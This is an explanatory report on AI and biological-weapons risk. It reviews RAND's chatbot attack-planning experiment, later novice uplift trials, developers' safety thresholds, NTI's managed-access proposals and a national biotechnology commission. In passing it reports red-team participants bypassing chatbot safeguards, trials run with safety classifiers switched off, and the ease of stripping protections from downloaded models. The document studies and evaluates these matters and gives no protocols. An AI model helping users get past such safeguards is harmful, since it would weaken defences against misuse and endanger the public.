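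The report recommended that health and defence agencies fund AI-assisted design of countermeasures, meaning vaccines, treatments and diagnostic tests. Stuart's institute had already used computational methods to design a COVID-19 vaccine. It was the first computationally designed protein medicine to complete a Phase III trial, the large trial that normally comes before approval. Researchers could also design antibodies on a computer, starting work anywhere in the world as soon as someone published the sequence of a new virus. Early in the pandemic, they had to isolate antibodies from the blood cells of people who had been infected.

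The committee also proposed a standing partnership between government and industry that could supply AI tools and computing power quickly in an emergency. It modelled the partnership on Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that accelerated COVID-19 vaccines, and on a consortium that gave researchers access to powerful computers during the pandemic. These proposals would be useful against natural outbreaks even if nobody misused AI to make a weapon, so they are easier to justify than measures that depend on a particular forecast about AI.

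### Open data and the risk it may create

The remaining recommendations concern biological data and are in tension with the if-then strategy. The National Academies committee recommended that research agencies create large, well-organised datasets for training AI, make them public and treat them as strategic assets. It also asked agencies to record where data came from and who had changed them, partly because an attacker could corrupt a public dataset and, through it, the models trained on it. But the committee had identified good data as the first sign of a dangerous capability. The surveillance networks it recommended could produce one of its own triggers, because they collect viral sequences linked to data on how disease spreads.

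The committee favored building the datasets and monitoring their use over restricting data. It argued that developers usually cannot tell which features of the training data lead a model to a particular prediction, so they cannot remove only the data that would enable harm. It also noted that data that help a model predict greater virulence may help it confirm that a virus used to deliver a vaccine is harmless. The committee considered leaving out whole categories of data impractical because the best models depend on having as much data as possible.

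The National Academies committee had also heard how restrictions can hinder vaccine research. Jason McLellan, a vaccine researcher, told it that scientists who wanted to design an mpox vaccine with AlphaFold 3 could not use it at first. The developers had planned to stop people from using the service to design certain viral sequences. The scientists got access several weeks later, a delay that could be harmful in an epidemic.

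Evo is a partial counterexample to the claim about excluding whole categories of data. Its developers deliberately left out viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants, and scientists still found the model useful, as the phages show. The committee was right that exclusion has a drawback, since leaving out those viruses makes a model less helpful for work on human vaccines. That loss may be acceptable for a general research tool but not for one meant to design vaccines.

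If publication triggers the assessment, officials begin to evaluate the danger only after people can copy the dataset, and they cannot recall the copies. An assessment before release would avoid this problem. The National Academies committee came close to proposing one when it wrote that a risk-benefit assessment "may be useful" in balancing protective research against misuse, but it did not recommend one or say who should carry it out.

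The National Academies committee described a middle option between publishing data openly and keeping it secret. All of Us, a health research programme at the National Institutes of Health, lets approved scientists analyse sensitive human data on its own computers. Their institutions must sign an agreement, and the scientists must complete training, pass an examination and accept a code of conduct. They cannot remove individual records or any AI model they train on the data. The committee doubted that this would suit biological datasets in general, because developers could not use a model outside the system, but it accepted that an agency could manage everything from the data to the finished tool this way if necessary. That inconvenience may be worth accepting for the small amount of data that links dangerous viruses to their most harmful traits.

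## RAND's test of chatbots in attack planning and the trials that followed

The best-known early experiment on general chatbots, as opposed to biological tools, is RAND's test of whether two of them helped people plan a biological attack. RAND announced the preliminary study in an October 2023 newsletter, *Could AI Be Misused to Plan Biological Attacks?* (2023), before it had results comparing teams with and without an LLM. Mouton and colleagues published those results in January 2024 and concluded in their abstract that the LLMs of the time "did not measurably change the risk" of an attack. The experiment was small, so how reassuring this finding is depends on what it could measure.

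### The teams and their scores

The main comparison had twelve teams of three people. Mouton and colleagues wrote four scenarios, each with a different kind of attacker, from a doomsday cult to a private military company, and assigned three teams to each. For each scenario, one team had only the internet, another also had a chatbot the report calls LLM A, and the third had the internet and LLM B. RAND did not name the two models. The teams had seven weeks to write an attack plan, and each member could spend no more than 80 hours on it.

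Four biology experts and four security experts then rated each plan's biological and operational feasibility separately, from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). They first scored the plans on their own, then met for two days, heard the reasons for each plan's lowest and highest scores, and scored again. The researchers combined the two ratings into a viability score by multiplying them and taking the square root. A plan rated 5 and 1 scores about 2.2, while a plan rated 3 on both scores 3, although both average 3. This makes sense because good biology is of little use to a group that cannot carry out the rest of its plan.

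| Scenario | Internet only | Internet and LLM A | Internet and LLM B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.21 | 2.87 | 1.98 |
| 2 | 4.32 | 5.11 | 3.24 |
| 3 | 3.57 | 2.37 | 3.24 |
| 4 | 2.99 | 4.22 | 3.37 |
| Average | 3.52 | 3.64 | 2.96 |

The eight teams with an LLM averaged 3.30, 0.22 points below the internet-only teams. The p-value was 0.64, so if LLMs made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 64 per cent of the time. No plan reached 7, the lowest score that counted as satisfactory.

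According to the chat logs and interviews, LLM A refused many questions, and most of its users went back to searching the internet. LLM B answered more freely, but its users had to spend time getting past its safeguards and checking its answers. These obstacles may explain why the LLMs helped so little. As Mouton and colleagues acknowledged, the experiment did not test versions without safeguards, so it could not show how much the same models would have helped without them.

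The researchers also ran three more teams, all with access to an LLM. Two had operational experience but knew little about biology or LLMs, and their plans ranked last and third from last among the fifteen. The third team was skilled at bypassing chatbots' safeguards and had no background in biology or operations, yet it earned the highest score, 5.24. The researchers attributed this to the team's careful reading of the scientific literature and said the LLM contributed little. They concluded that a team's make-up mattered more than access to an LLM.

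The top-scoring team finished late, and only four experts rated its plan, without the two-day discussion that lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average. A similar reduction would have put the team second, behind one that used LLM A.

### What twelve teams could detect

The scores in the table are enough to work out how large an effect the experiment could have found. The variance, a measure of how widely scores spread around their average, is about 0.34 for the four internet-only teams and 0.99 for the eight LLM teams. The standard error of the difference between the two averages is then:

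√(0.34/4 + 0.99/8) ≈ 0.46 points

With so few teams, a difference must be about 2.25 standard errors from zero, or 1.03 points here, to be statistically significant. The 95 per cent confidence interval is compatible with LLMs making plans anywhere from 1.25 points worse to 0.80 points better.

Mouton and colleagues said that their sample could have detected a change of approximately 1.0 point. That is correct if it means the smallest observed gap that would have been statistically significant. But if LLMs improved plans by one point on average, an experiment of this size would miss the effect about half the time. The true improvement would have to be about 1.4 points for the experiment to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. The researchers also estimated that they would need ten times as many teams for a gap of 0.22 to be significant. The same arithmetic suggests they would need about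 sixteen times as many, or nearly 200 teams.

The null result makes it unlikely that the chatbots of summer 2023, with their safeguards on, turned the average team's poor plan into a workable one, though a smaller benefit remains possible. Even at the top of the interval, the average plan's score would have risen only from 3.5 to 4.3, and a score of 4 still means a plan with multiple flaws.

The average may also be the wrong measure. One very good plan could matter more than ten mediocre ones, and an LLM that helped a few capable teams and misled the rest might leave the average unchanged. The LLM teams did produce both the best and the worst of the main twelve plans, but there were twice as many LLM teams as other teams, so a wider range is to be expected, and the difference in spread could easily be chance.

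Mouton and colleagues went further than their data supported when they wrote that attack planning lies beyond the "capability frontier" of these LLMs. The internet-only teams did not produce a satisfactory plan either, so the task may have been too hard for three people with 240 hours between them. The researchers were more careful at the end of the report, where they said that their results could not disprove that a risk exists.

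The RAND researchers tested only planning and expected the laboratory work to be harder. As evidence, they cited a terrorism database that records 36 biological attacks among 209,706 attacks over fifty years, with a median death toll of zero. (That is about 0.02 per cent, but the report gives 0.0001 per cent, which appears to be a slip.) Biological attacks in the database are rare and mostly ineffective, but nearly all of its records predate useful chatbots.

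Walsh (2024), writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, objected that RAND had presented a finding about plans as if it applied to attacks. He made a similar criticism of OpenAI's conclusion, from its own experiment, that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift". OpenAI's participants worked alone to find the steps of one specified scenario, and anyone who missed an early step got no credit for later ones. OpenAI also applied a statistical correction that raised the threshold for significance. Walsh pointed out that the results would have been significant without it.

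### RAND's second opinion

By the end of 2024, the view that chatbots added little had spread well beyond RAND. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) concluded that publicly available LLMs did not meaningfully increase the risk that someone could plan and conduct an attack, compared with internet access. RAND then published Brent and McKelvey's *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (2025), which argued nearly the opposite. It appeared as a working paper in June and in final form on December 31.

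Brent and McKelvey criticized existing safety assessments for assuming that weapons development requires tacit knowledge that a text-based system cannot supply. They also argued that the usual benchmarks miss much of the help an LLM can give, both to beginners and to people who already have some skill.

Brent and McKelvey answered the first complaint by breaking tacit knowledge into parts. An experienced scientist may never have written down how to choose between two methods or what to do when a step fails, but someone could write it down, and an LLM could then pass it on. They called the things a project needs "elements of success" and argued that an LLM can describe many of them. Their main historical example was the Norwegian extremist who made explosives for his 2011 attack without formal scientific training. *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), a commentary by a University of Virginia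 researcher, describes how he relied on online sources, adapted to practical constraints and repeatedly solved unexpected problems. Brent and McKelvey considered his chemistry more complex than the laboratory manipulations used in work with animal viruses.

They then questioned three models from 2024, Llama 3.1 405B, ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and reported that all three gave accurate guidance on recovering a known virus from synthetic DNA.

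The bomb-maker's case shows that a determined amateur can teach himself difficult technical work. It does not show how often amateurs succeed, because Brent and McKelvey chose a man who had succeeded. He also worked with chemicals, which, unlike pathogens, do not have to be kept alive. He had no LLM, so his case is evidence against tacit knowledge as a barrier, but not evidence that AI lowers that barrier.

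The conversations with the models had no internet-only comparison group, and nobody followed the instructions in a laboratory. People who know the subject can ask precise questions and notice a bad answer, whereas a novice may do neither. Brent and McKelvey showed that the models could provide the information. Uplift requires this, but they did not measure uplift itself.

The two RAND papers are easier to reconcile than their titles suggest, because they address different questions and neither answer implies the other. Mouton and colleagues asked whether teams wrote better plans with the chatbots of 2023, and Brent and McKelvey asked whether the models of 2024 could explain a laboratory process. The first paper is a research report on an experiment, while the second belongs to a series that RAND describes as presenting perspectives on policy issues. RAND's researchers publish under their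 own names and do not have to agree with one another.

Researchers still disagree about how reassuring the difficulty of laboratory work is. Mouton and colleagues treated it as an obstacle beyond planning, while Brent and McKelvey thought that much of the skill involved could be put into words. Finding out required testing beginners in a laboratory.

### The laboratory trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reported the largest public trial of this kind. Active Site, a research organisation in Massachusetts, recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. It randomly assigned 77 of them to use LLMs and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions in an equipped laboratory over eight weeks in the summer of 2025.

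Participants worked on five tasks that together resemble the process of producing a virus from a known genetic sequence, using a harmless virus of the kind that carries gene therapies. Staff gave them objectives and safety training, but no protocols or help. The main measure, which the researchers had registered in advance, was how many people completed the three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

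In the LLM group, four people (5.2 per cent) completed all three tasks, compared with five (6.6 per cent) in the internet group. If two more participants in the LLM group had finished, that group would have had the higher completion rate.

With only nine successes, the trial provided little evidence on the main question. The success rate with LLMs was 0.79 times the rate without them, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so LLMs might have cut completions to about a quarter or raised them to more than two and a half times. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without LLMs and 40 per cent with them. At the internet group's observed success rate, the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73 per cent chance of detecting a tripling.

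The results for individual tasks were more informative. In cell culture, 53 of the 77 people with LLMs succeeded, against 42 of the 76 without, and the LLM group succeeded about six days sooner. The difference in success rates fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.059). Hong and colleagues also divided the work into 22 smaller steps, and a larger share of the LLM group completed each one except the last step of the DNA task.

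After seeing how few people had finished, the researchers combined the evidence from all five tasks in a statistical model that allowed for differences in participants' ability. They estimated that an LLM makes success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely (95 per cent credible interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5 per cent probability that the effect is positive. If 20 in every 100 novices could complete a task with the internet alone, the central estimate implies that about 28 would complete it with an LLM, with an interval of 15 to 52.

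These numbers are probably best read as showing a modest benefit. But the researchers chose this analysis after the main one was uninformative, and the upper end of the interval would be a large effect. "No significant difference" and "1.4-fold uplift" both describe the trial accurately, and quoting only one gives the wrong impression.

The design differed from RAND's in ways that affect comparison. Participants could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the companies' safety classifiers switched off, so refusals were less likely to obscure the models' knowledge. But Active Site supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some tasks and did not ask participants to combine them into one project. Completing the tasks therefore did not show that a participant could run such a project alone.

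Participants may also have used the models poorly. They had four hours of training, and 40 per cent of the LLM group never uploaded an image. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single LLM. However, participants who used LLMs more did no better at cell culture, so heavier use would not necessarily have changed the result.

Sentinel Bio and the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, helped fund the trial, and each had a representative on the advisory board that authorised publication. Developers have an interest in a finding of little uplift. But the funders had no authority over the design, and the advance registration and blind assessment made it harder for anyone to influence the result.

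### Bad advice or clumsy hands

The same generation of models appeared far more useful for computer-based tasks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with LLMs were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They beat experts on three of the four tests with expert scores, although the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question.

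LLMs working alone often did better than novices who used them, so the novices were not getting everything the models could offer. Most participants said safeguards gave them little difficulty. The ratio of 4.16 is not directly comparable to the laboratory trial's 1.42, because it measures correct answers rather than completed physical tasks. Still, the contrast suggests that test scores are a poor guide to what a beginner can do in a laboratory.

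One explanation is tacit knowledge. In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans of RAND and the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio offered another in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, based on the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks from the Active Site trial. They looked at the DNA task, in which participants had to choose the right materials on a computer before doing anything by hand.

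In the original analysis, 56 people in the LLM group requested the right materials but only 12 of them succeeded, which suggested a lack of manual skill. Rodriguez and colleagues found that many of the 56 had requested several items and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had made choices that could have worked, so the success rate in the hands-on stage was as high as 41 per cent, rather than 21 per cent. Those 29 may have been more able than the others, who might not have done as well even with better advice. Still, some of the failures that had seemed to show poor manual skill came from using the wrong materials, a mistake that an LLM should have been able to prevent but often made itself.

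Rodriguez and colleagues also reported that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and answer badly worded questions better. If this is right, a repeat of the trial would probably find more uplift. This prediction is based on the quality of the models' advice, and new novices could still fail for other reasons.

The Active Site trial partly supports both sides of the argument over tacit knowledge. More than half of the internet-only group learned to keep cells alive, a skill that experts often expect people to learn from a mentor. This fits the argument Jia, Bostock and Mak make in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, a SecureBio essay of October 2026, that the simplest routes to misuse need only basic techniques. They say a beginner can learn these in days or weeks, while the judgment needed to diagnose an unfamiliar failure takes years. Yet 144 of the trial's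 153 participants failed to complete the three central tasks in eight weeks, even with a laboratory provided.

The trial gives less support to Brent and McKelvey's claim about the models themselves. They got accurate guidance from 2024 models, while novices in the trial often got wrong advice from newer ones. The tasks were not identical, but the most likely reason is that the quality of the answers depends heavily on who is asking. Better models may reduce that dependence, since they need less help from the user to give a good answer.

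### Thresholds that companies set for themselves

AI developers released their models before this argument was settled. Anthropic ties its safeguards to a series of AI Safety Levels, and in 2025 it applied the stricter Level 3 to Claude Opus 4. Zhang and colleagues report that Anthropic's own trials contributed to the decision, because they showed notable uplift for novices planning how to acquire a biological weapon. They also note that earlier uplift studies had as few as eight to ten participants. OpenAI's comparable category, "High capability", calls for tighter security and protections against misuse before a model is released.

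These decisions rest on tests that the companies design, run and interpret themselves. The companies also ask a different question from the academic researchers. When a model's plausible effects range from slightly hindering an attacker to helping one greatly, a researcher reports no significant effect, but a developer may add safeguards because serious help cannot be ruled out. Both responses are reasonable, so a company's announcement of tighter protections does not mean that its model has been shown to be dangerous.

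| Study | Models tested | Who produced the evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouton and colleagues | Two unnamed LLMs, summer 2023 | RAND | Plans 0.22 points worse with an LLM, not significant |
| OpenAI's experiment, as described by Walsh | GPT-4 | The developer itself | "At most a mild uplift" |
| Brent and McKelvey | Three LLMs from 2024 | RAND, without a comparison group | Accurate guidance on a laboratory process |
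| Anthropic's novice trials, as described by Zhang and colleagues | Claude 3.7 and Claude 4, 2025 | The developer itself | Notable uplift in acquisition planning |
| Zhang and colleagues | Leading LLMs of mid-2025 | Scale AI, SecureBio and universities | 4.16 times as accurate on computer tasks |
| Hong and colleagues | Leading LLMs of mid-2025 | Active Site | About 1.4 times as likely to complete a typical laboratory task |

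Successive editions of the International AI Safety Report, which a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio prepares for governments, have expressed greater concern without claiming certainty. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025), published that January, described growing evidence that AI was lowering some barriers but said that its real-world impact "remains unclear", partly because key evidence is secret. An October update, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), said that AI systems could soon help users develop biological weapons, though the evidence was "limited and contested", and described developers' extra safeguards as precautionary. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reported that LLMs let novices find and interpret relevant information faster than internet searches do, and that safeguards had improved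 but remained imperfect. It said that "some experts" believe this faster access makes weapons development somewhat easier.

Specialists were still divided in the autumn of 2026. Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist at Stanford, thought current chatbots had a relatively limited effect on biological risk and expected models built for biology to matter more, according to the Greek news site Enikos, which summarised a *New York Times* analysis. Filippa Lentzos was more concerned about organisations that already have laboratories and trained staff, because AI can amplify their expertise. She was quoted in Digi24's *Inteligența artificială, folosită în experimente cu virusuri periculoase*, a Romanian summary of a *Guardian* article. Digi24 also says that Anthropic reported five cases in September in which researchers had tried to use Claude for potentially dangerous work with viruses or toxins. Those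 cases are self-reported too, and legitimate laboratories do similar work to prepare for pandemics.

The trials with novices provide little evidence about skilled users, and RAND's own research has broadened since 2024. *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities* (Persaud, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to grade LLMs' laboratory protocols without paying experts to read each one. RAND Europe helped score specialist biological tools, and in June 2026 Lee, Worland and colleagues tested whether seven LLM agents could choose and operate such tools, in *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* The agents managed the first steps, which could reduce the expertise a user needs. Lee and colleagues recommended testing next whether agents can use the tools to design something. In August 2026, RAND proposed nine strategies for reducing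 the danger from AI-enabled weapons, according to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026).

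## NTI's 2023 interview study and its proposals

NTI released its report alongside the British AI Safety Summit in October 2023. There was little experimental evidence at the time about how people might misuse chatbots or biological tools, so Sarah Carter and four colleagues asked specialists what they expected. Carter is a science policy consultant, and Nicole Wheeler, then at the University of Birmingham, builds machine-learning methods for tracking pathogens. The other three authors worked for NTI, including Jaime Yassif, who led its biological programme.

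NTI interviewed more than 30 people to learn what AI could do, or would soon do, for people who engineer living systems, what this meant for biosecurity, and how to prevent misuse without blocking useful work. It then discussed the preliminary findings at an online workshop in August 2023. NTI did not seek a consensus or count how many experts held each view. It attributed views to "a few", "several" or "many" experts, so a reader cannot tell whether a minority view came from two people or ten.

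Carter and colleagues named 27 participants. They included Lynda Stuart, who later co-chaired the National Academies committee, and Greg McKelvey, then a White House biosecurity official, who later argued at RAND that AI models increase the risk of biological weapons. Employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind also took part. All 27 worked at institutions in the United States or Europe, although the study called for worldwide cooperation.

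### What the interviewees expected

Nearly all the interviewees thought that someone could use an LLM to learn how to do harm with a toxin or pathogen. They disagreed about how much more this offered than a search engine. Several thought that a chatbot could quickly give a newcomer an undergraduate's understanding of a topic, or even a doctoral student's. But the experts found the models imprecise on more technical questions, and novices might not recognise an invented answer.

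Interviewees also disagreed about tacit knowledge. Many laboratory scientists expected practical obstacles to stop most attackers, while others pointed out that LLMs had already directed users to companies that run experiments for paying customers. Nobody knew how far such a company might unwittingly help an attacker. Some thought LLMs could also help people trained in a neighbouring field, who already have laboratory skills.

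Many interviewees warned that protein design tools would make it harder for DNA suppliers to recognise dangerous orders.

Interviewees agreed much less about how far these tools would advance. Some expected designs unlike anything in nature within five years. Others doubted that a tool could design a wholly new agent, because its behaviour in people would depend on so many interactions. Users reported that even in their most successful tasks, only 20 to 50 per cent of single-protein designs worked, and errors compound as designs become more complicated. If a design had five parts, each with an independent 50 per cent chance of working, the whole would work about 3 per cent of the time. The AI-designed phages of 2025 arrived well within the five years, although their designers started from a natural phage.

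Few interviewees worried about automated laboratories. Robots had already carried out some chemistry research from start to finish, and in 2009 a system called Adam worked out what certain yeast genes do, with people only restocking supplies and removing waste. But laboratory robots struggled with thick liquids, unfamiliar equipment and mammalian cells. The interviewees who were concerned thought that automation might help a state weapons programme, and that it could generate pathogen data for public health which someone else would use to train a more dangerous design tool.

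Some interviewees expected LLMs to start operating specialist tools for people who could not use them alone. LLM agents managed the first steps in RAND's June 2026 test, which gives that prediction some support.

### Whether concerned experts produced the concern

NTI exists to prevent catastrophes, and many of the people it interviewed work on the same problem, so their concern is unsurprising. Carter and colleagues answered this objection only indirectly and in part, by presenting the interviewees' views, including their disagreements, separately from the recommendations, which Carter and colleagues described as solely their own.

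The list of participants weakens the objection somewhat. Judging by their job titles, about 12 of the 27 were biologists or biotechnologists with no security role. Some of the most sceptical remarks came from people who worked in laboratories or knew the design tools well. The participants were also less worried about automated laboratories than a group selected for being alarmed would probably have been.

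The study's questions are harder to defend. NTI asked interviewees about the main biosecurity concerns, "if any", which allowed them to answer that there were none. But it also asked which AI models carry the biggest risk of misuse, which is difficult to answer without accepting that some of them are risky.

The reported agreement was also modest. Experts broadly agreed that AI would let more people engineer biology and would therefore pose "some biosecurity risks". That is compatible with almost any view of how large those risks are. Interviews are a good way to learn what might go wrong and where specialists disagree, but these ones gave no basis for estimating the chance of the "global biological catastrophe" that Carter and colleagues warned about. A year later, in *Developing Guardrails for AI Biodesign Tools*, Carter, Wheeler and colleagues (2024) acknowledged that it was still unclear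 how people could misuse biological tools, who could do so effectively, and how easily they could turn a design into something physical.

### The six recommendations

| Recommendation | Who would act | Intended effect |
|---|---|---|
| Create an international AI-Bio Forum | AI developers, with biosecurity experts from government and civil society | Developers share safeguards and warnings instead of working alone |
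| Make national oversight faster and more adaptable | Governments | Policy keeps pace with the tools |
| Use existing guardrails widely | AI developers, with government incentives | Tests find dangers before release, and refusals and access controls limit misuse afterwards |
| Research further guardrails | AI developers and biosecurity experts | Controls on tools, computing power or data stop misuse that current safeguards miss |
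| Strengthen checks where designs become physical | DNA suppliers, laboratories for hire and governments | Someone with a dangerous design cannot get the materials or services to make it |
| Invest in pandemic preparedness | Governments, development banks and other funders | Early detection and fast vaccines limit the harm from an attack that succeeds |

Carter and colleagues described these measures as layers, none of which would stop every attacker.

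The proposal for "radically new" national governance is the vaguest. Carter and colleagues suggested that governments simplify rule-making, write policy with outside AI experts, give more authority to non-governmental bodies and set expiry dates for experimental arrangements. But they named no agency to do this, and companies that help write rules may write them to suit themselves. Similarly, a few interviewees said that compulsory guardrails could serve the commercial interests of large LLM developers. In 2025 NTI was more specific, asking Congress to create a single agency for bioscience and biotechnology governance.

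*The Convergence of Artificial Intelligence and the Life Sciences* includes computing power in its research agenda, although many interviewees doubted that controlling it would help. Restricting access to large computers might cover the largest LLMs, but people can train many biological tools on modest equipment. Removing pathogen data from public databases could damage tools that have nothing to do with disease, because pathogens account for an outsized share of the DNA and protein records.

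For the physical stage, Carter and colleagues wanted governments to require DNA screening by law and to extend customer checks to companies that run experiments for others. One option was a central organisation that would verify each customer once and issue a credential that many suppliers could accept. It might also detect someone's repeated attempts to get around screening, which would be hard for any single supplier to spot.

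### How managed access would work

Much of NTI's later work concerns managed access to biological tools, because other safeguards depend on it. Carter and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that anyone with a full copy of a model can remove some of its protections by deleting a few lines of code. Leaving dangerous material out of the training data may not work either. The developers of OpenFold, an open version of AlphaFold 2, found that leaving out broad groups of protein shapes had only a limited effect on how well the model handled those shapes.

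Carter and Butchello (2026), in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, proposed a voluntary system that would work roughly as follows.

1. **Rate the tool.** The developer assigns a risk level from 1 to 4, according to how much the tool could help someone make a harmful agent. The level may rise if the tool uses new experimental data, produces designs unlike those in nature or works across many organisms. A program that predicts whether proteins will interact would be at level 1. A model trained on the genomes of high-risk pathogens and validated with new experiments would be at level 4.
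2. **Decide what to share.** The developer can release the full model, including its code, training data and weights (the numbers it learned in training). Alternatively, the developer can host it and let people send requests through an application programming interface, or API.
3. **Check the user.** The developer does this, or a platform that hosts the tool does it on the developer's behalf.
4. **Keep some control afterwards.** The host of an API can monitor requests and refuse suspicious ones. For full copies at levels 3 and 4, a licence forbids the user from passing the model on.

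| Risk level | Checks for a full copy | Checks for use through an API |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | None |
| 2 | Contact details and institutional affiliation | None |
| 3 | Stronger proof of identity, links to the scientific community and a reason for access | Contact details and institutional affiliation |
| 4 | All the level 3 checks, plus evidence of a specific project | Stronger proof of identity, links to the scientific community and a reason for access |

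Suppose a vaccine researcher wants to use a level 4 tool. For API access, she might have a video call with the developer and point to her publications. To download the model, she might also have to show a grant document, and the developer might contact one of her colleagues who knows about the project.

The system depends on the ratings developers give their own tools. Carter and Butchello gave developers examples and a list of misuse scenarios, but no numerical thresholds, and acknowledged that many lack the expertise for a full risk assessment. An academic who wants a tool to be widely used and cited has a reason to choose a low level. A rating can also become outdated. Successful laboratory tests are grounds for a higher level, so an experiment like the one with phages could raise the rating of a model that people have already downloaded.

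Even if the rating is accurate, the checks show who a person is much better than what they intend. A trained scientist at a recognised institution would pass most of them, so managed access probably protects better against outsiders than against insiders.

Feldman, Feldman and Anton (2026), in *Know Your Scientist*, also favoured checking users. They argued that filters on a model's outputs are poorly suited to biology because nobody can reliably predict what a new sequence will do. They proposed three tiers of checks, inspired by anti-money-laundering rules.

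### What it costs open science

Scientists release code and models so that others can check their results and build on them, and many journals and funders require this. When *Nature* published the AlphaFold 3 paper without requiring Google DeepMind to release the code, researchers criticised both the journal and the company. According to Carter and colleagues, the company then promised to release the model's weights and the code for running it.

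Managed access also requires money for computers to run an API and staff to check users, but academic laboratories usually receive little or no funding to maintain a finished project. Scientists at rich, established universities can prove their legitimacy more easily than those at new or poorly funded institutions, particularly in poorer countries. One of Carter and Butchello's interviewees thought some scientists might refuse to identify themselves for fear that their research would make them targets for funding cuts or intimidation.

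Carter and Butchello replied that an open model is not necessarily an accessible one. Many biologists cannot run a large model, and an API spares them the programming and the expensive hardware. This is a good answer for people who only want a model's predictions, but researchers who want to examine how a model works need the full copy. Carter and Butchello asked developers to accept peer review and reproducibility as legitimate reasons for having one whenever possible. That should protect most established researchers, though an unknown outsider with a good idea may still find it harder to get access.

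Microsoft has already used tiered access for data and tools from a study of whether AI-redesigned sequences could get past DNA screening. The study was published in *Science*, but the researchers had judged some of the material too easy to misuse to release openly. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccine development, says it plans a tiered system for its own platform. Such measures are still exceptions, and NTI estimates that fewer than 3 per cent of biological AI models have any safeguards against misuse.

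### The forum and the screening organisation

Within months, NTI acted on its proposal for an international forum. In April 2024 it held an online meeting of more than 25 people, including representatives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind and experts from China, India and Nigeria. NTI published one participant's remark at the meeting that AI's benefits "will take investment to realize, but the risks will come for free". NTI now calls the body the AIxBio Global Forum.

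The forum's members include specialists from Jordan, Singapore and several other countries not represented in the 2023 interviews. According to NTI consultant Nikki Teran, more than 50 experts attended the first sessions of its two working groups, one on guardrails for biological tools and the other on assessing risks. In 2025 more than 35 experts backed a statement asking governments, companies, scientists and funders to act, and NTI presented it in Geneva at a meeting on strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention. In 2026 the forum began publishing surveys of new developments. According to the spring edition, biological tools were making steady, incremental progress, and AI coding agents were making computational biology easier to enter.

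The forum cannot require anyone to do anything. Some of the 2023 interviewees wanted a formal body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, while others thought AI was changing too quickly for central oversight. The forum is closer to what the second group would accept. The outputs listed on NTI's *AIxBio Global Forum* page are mostly statements, surveys and policy advice, and none is a safeguard that AI developers have jointly agreed to adopt. Google DeepMind is the only leading AI developer among the members' listed employers, although some members chose not to be listed.

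NTI also incubated the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), which promotes common standards for DNA synthesis screening. DNA suppliers can use its screening resources, called the Common Mechanism, when deciding whether to fill an order, so IBBIS can influence practice more directly than the forum's statements can. IBBIS also worked with Microsoft on the tiered release. NTI has since developed a metadata standard intended to help suppliers understand what an AI-generated sequence is for, even if it resembles no sequence they know.

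For the forum's newest project, NTI and Concordia AI convened a working group in 2026 of organisations from China, the European Union, Britain and the United States that test AI systems for dangerous biological capabilities. The organisations hope to make their results comparable, so that a developer in one country can interpret a test from another. NTI (2026) cautions that such tests can measure a model's abilities, its safeguards or the help it gives people, but none directly measures biological risk.

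## The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology

Section 1091 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2022 created the commission. According to the Congressional Research Service, the act required the commission to consider the "methods, means, and investments" needed to advance and secure American biotechnology, so promoting the technology was part of its job from the start.

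The commission's first chair was Jason Kelly, the head of Ginkgo Bioworks, which engineers organisms for other companies. He had left by the time of the final report, when Senator Todd Young was chair and eleven of the original twelve members remained. Four of the eleven sit in Congress, two from each chamber and two from each party: Young, Senator Alex Padilla, and Representatives Stephanie Bice and Ro Khanna. The other seven come from industry, universities, and the defence and intelligence agencies, and include Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. The four members of Congress can introduce the bills they recommend, which no National Academies committee can do. They also know what their colleagues are likely to vote for, which may have shaped what they proposed.

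*Charting the Future of Biotechnology* (2025), NSCEB's final report, is based on research done between April 2023 and February 2025. The commission met with more than 1,800 people from over 30 countries, visited laboratories, farms and military bases, and reviewed classified and public material. All the commissioners endorsed the report. They also issued a classified annex, which people with a security clearance and a need to know can request.

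The commission consulted far more broadly than any other body in this field, but its account of its method doesn't break down the 1,800 people by profession or explain how it weighed what they said. Meetings on this scale are a good way to learn what is holding companies back but a poor way to measure whether an AI model helps an attacker, and the commission ran no experiment on that. The annex may contain a threat assessment that the National Academies committee could not have made, but outsiders can't check it.

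### How the commission's treatment of AI changed

NSCEB's *Interim Report*, published in December 2023, presented AI mainly as a reason to act quickly, because AI was speeding up biotechnology while China invested heavily. The commission noted that someone could use biotechnology to create "novel weaponry" and that biotechnology might also be the best defence. Its plan for further work has about six pages on preparing the government, ten on innovation and three on misuse.

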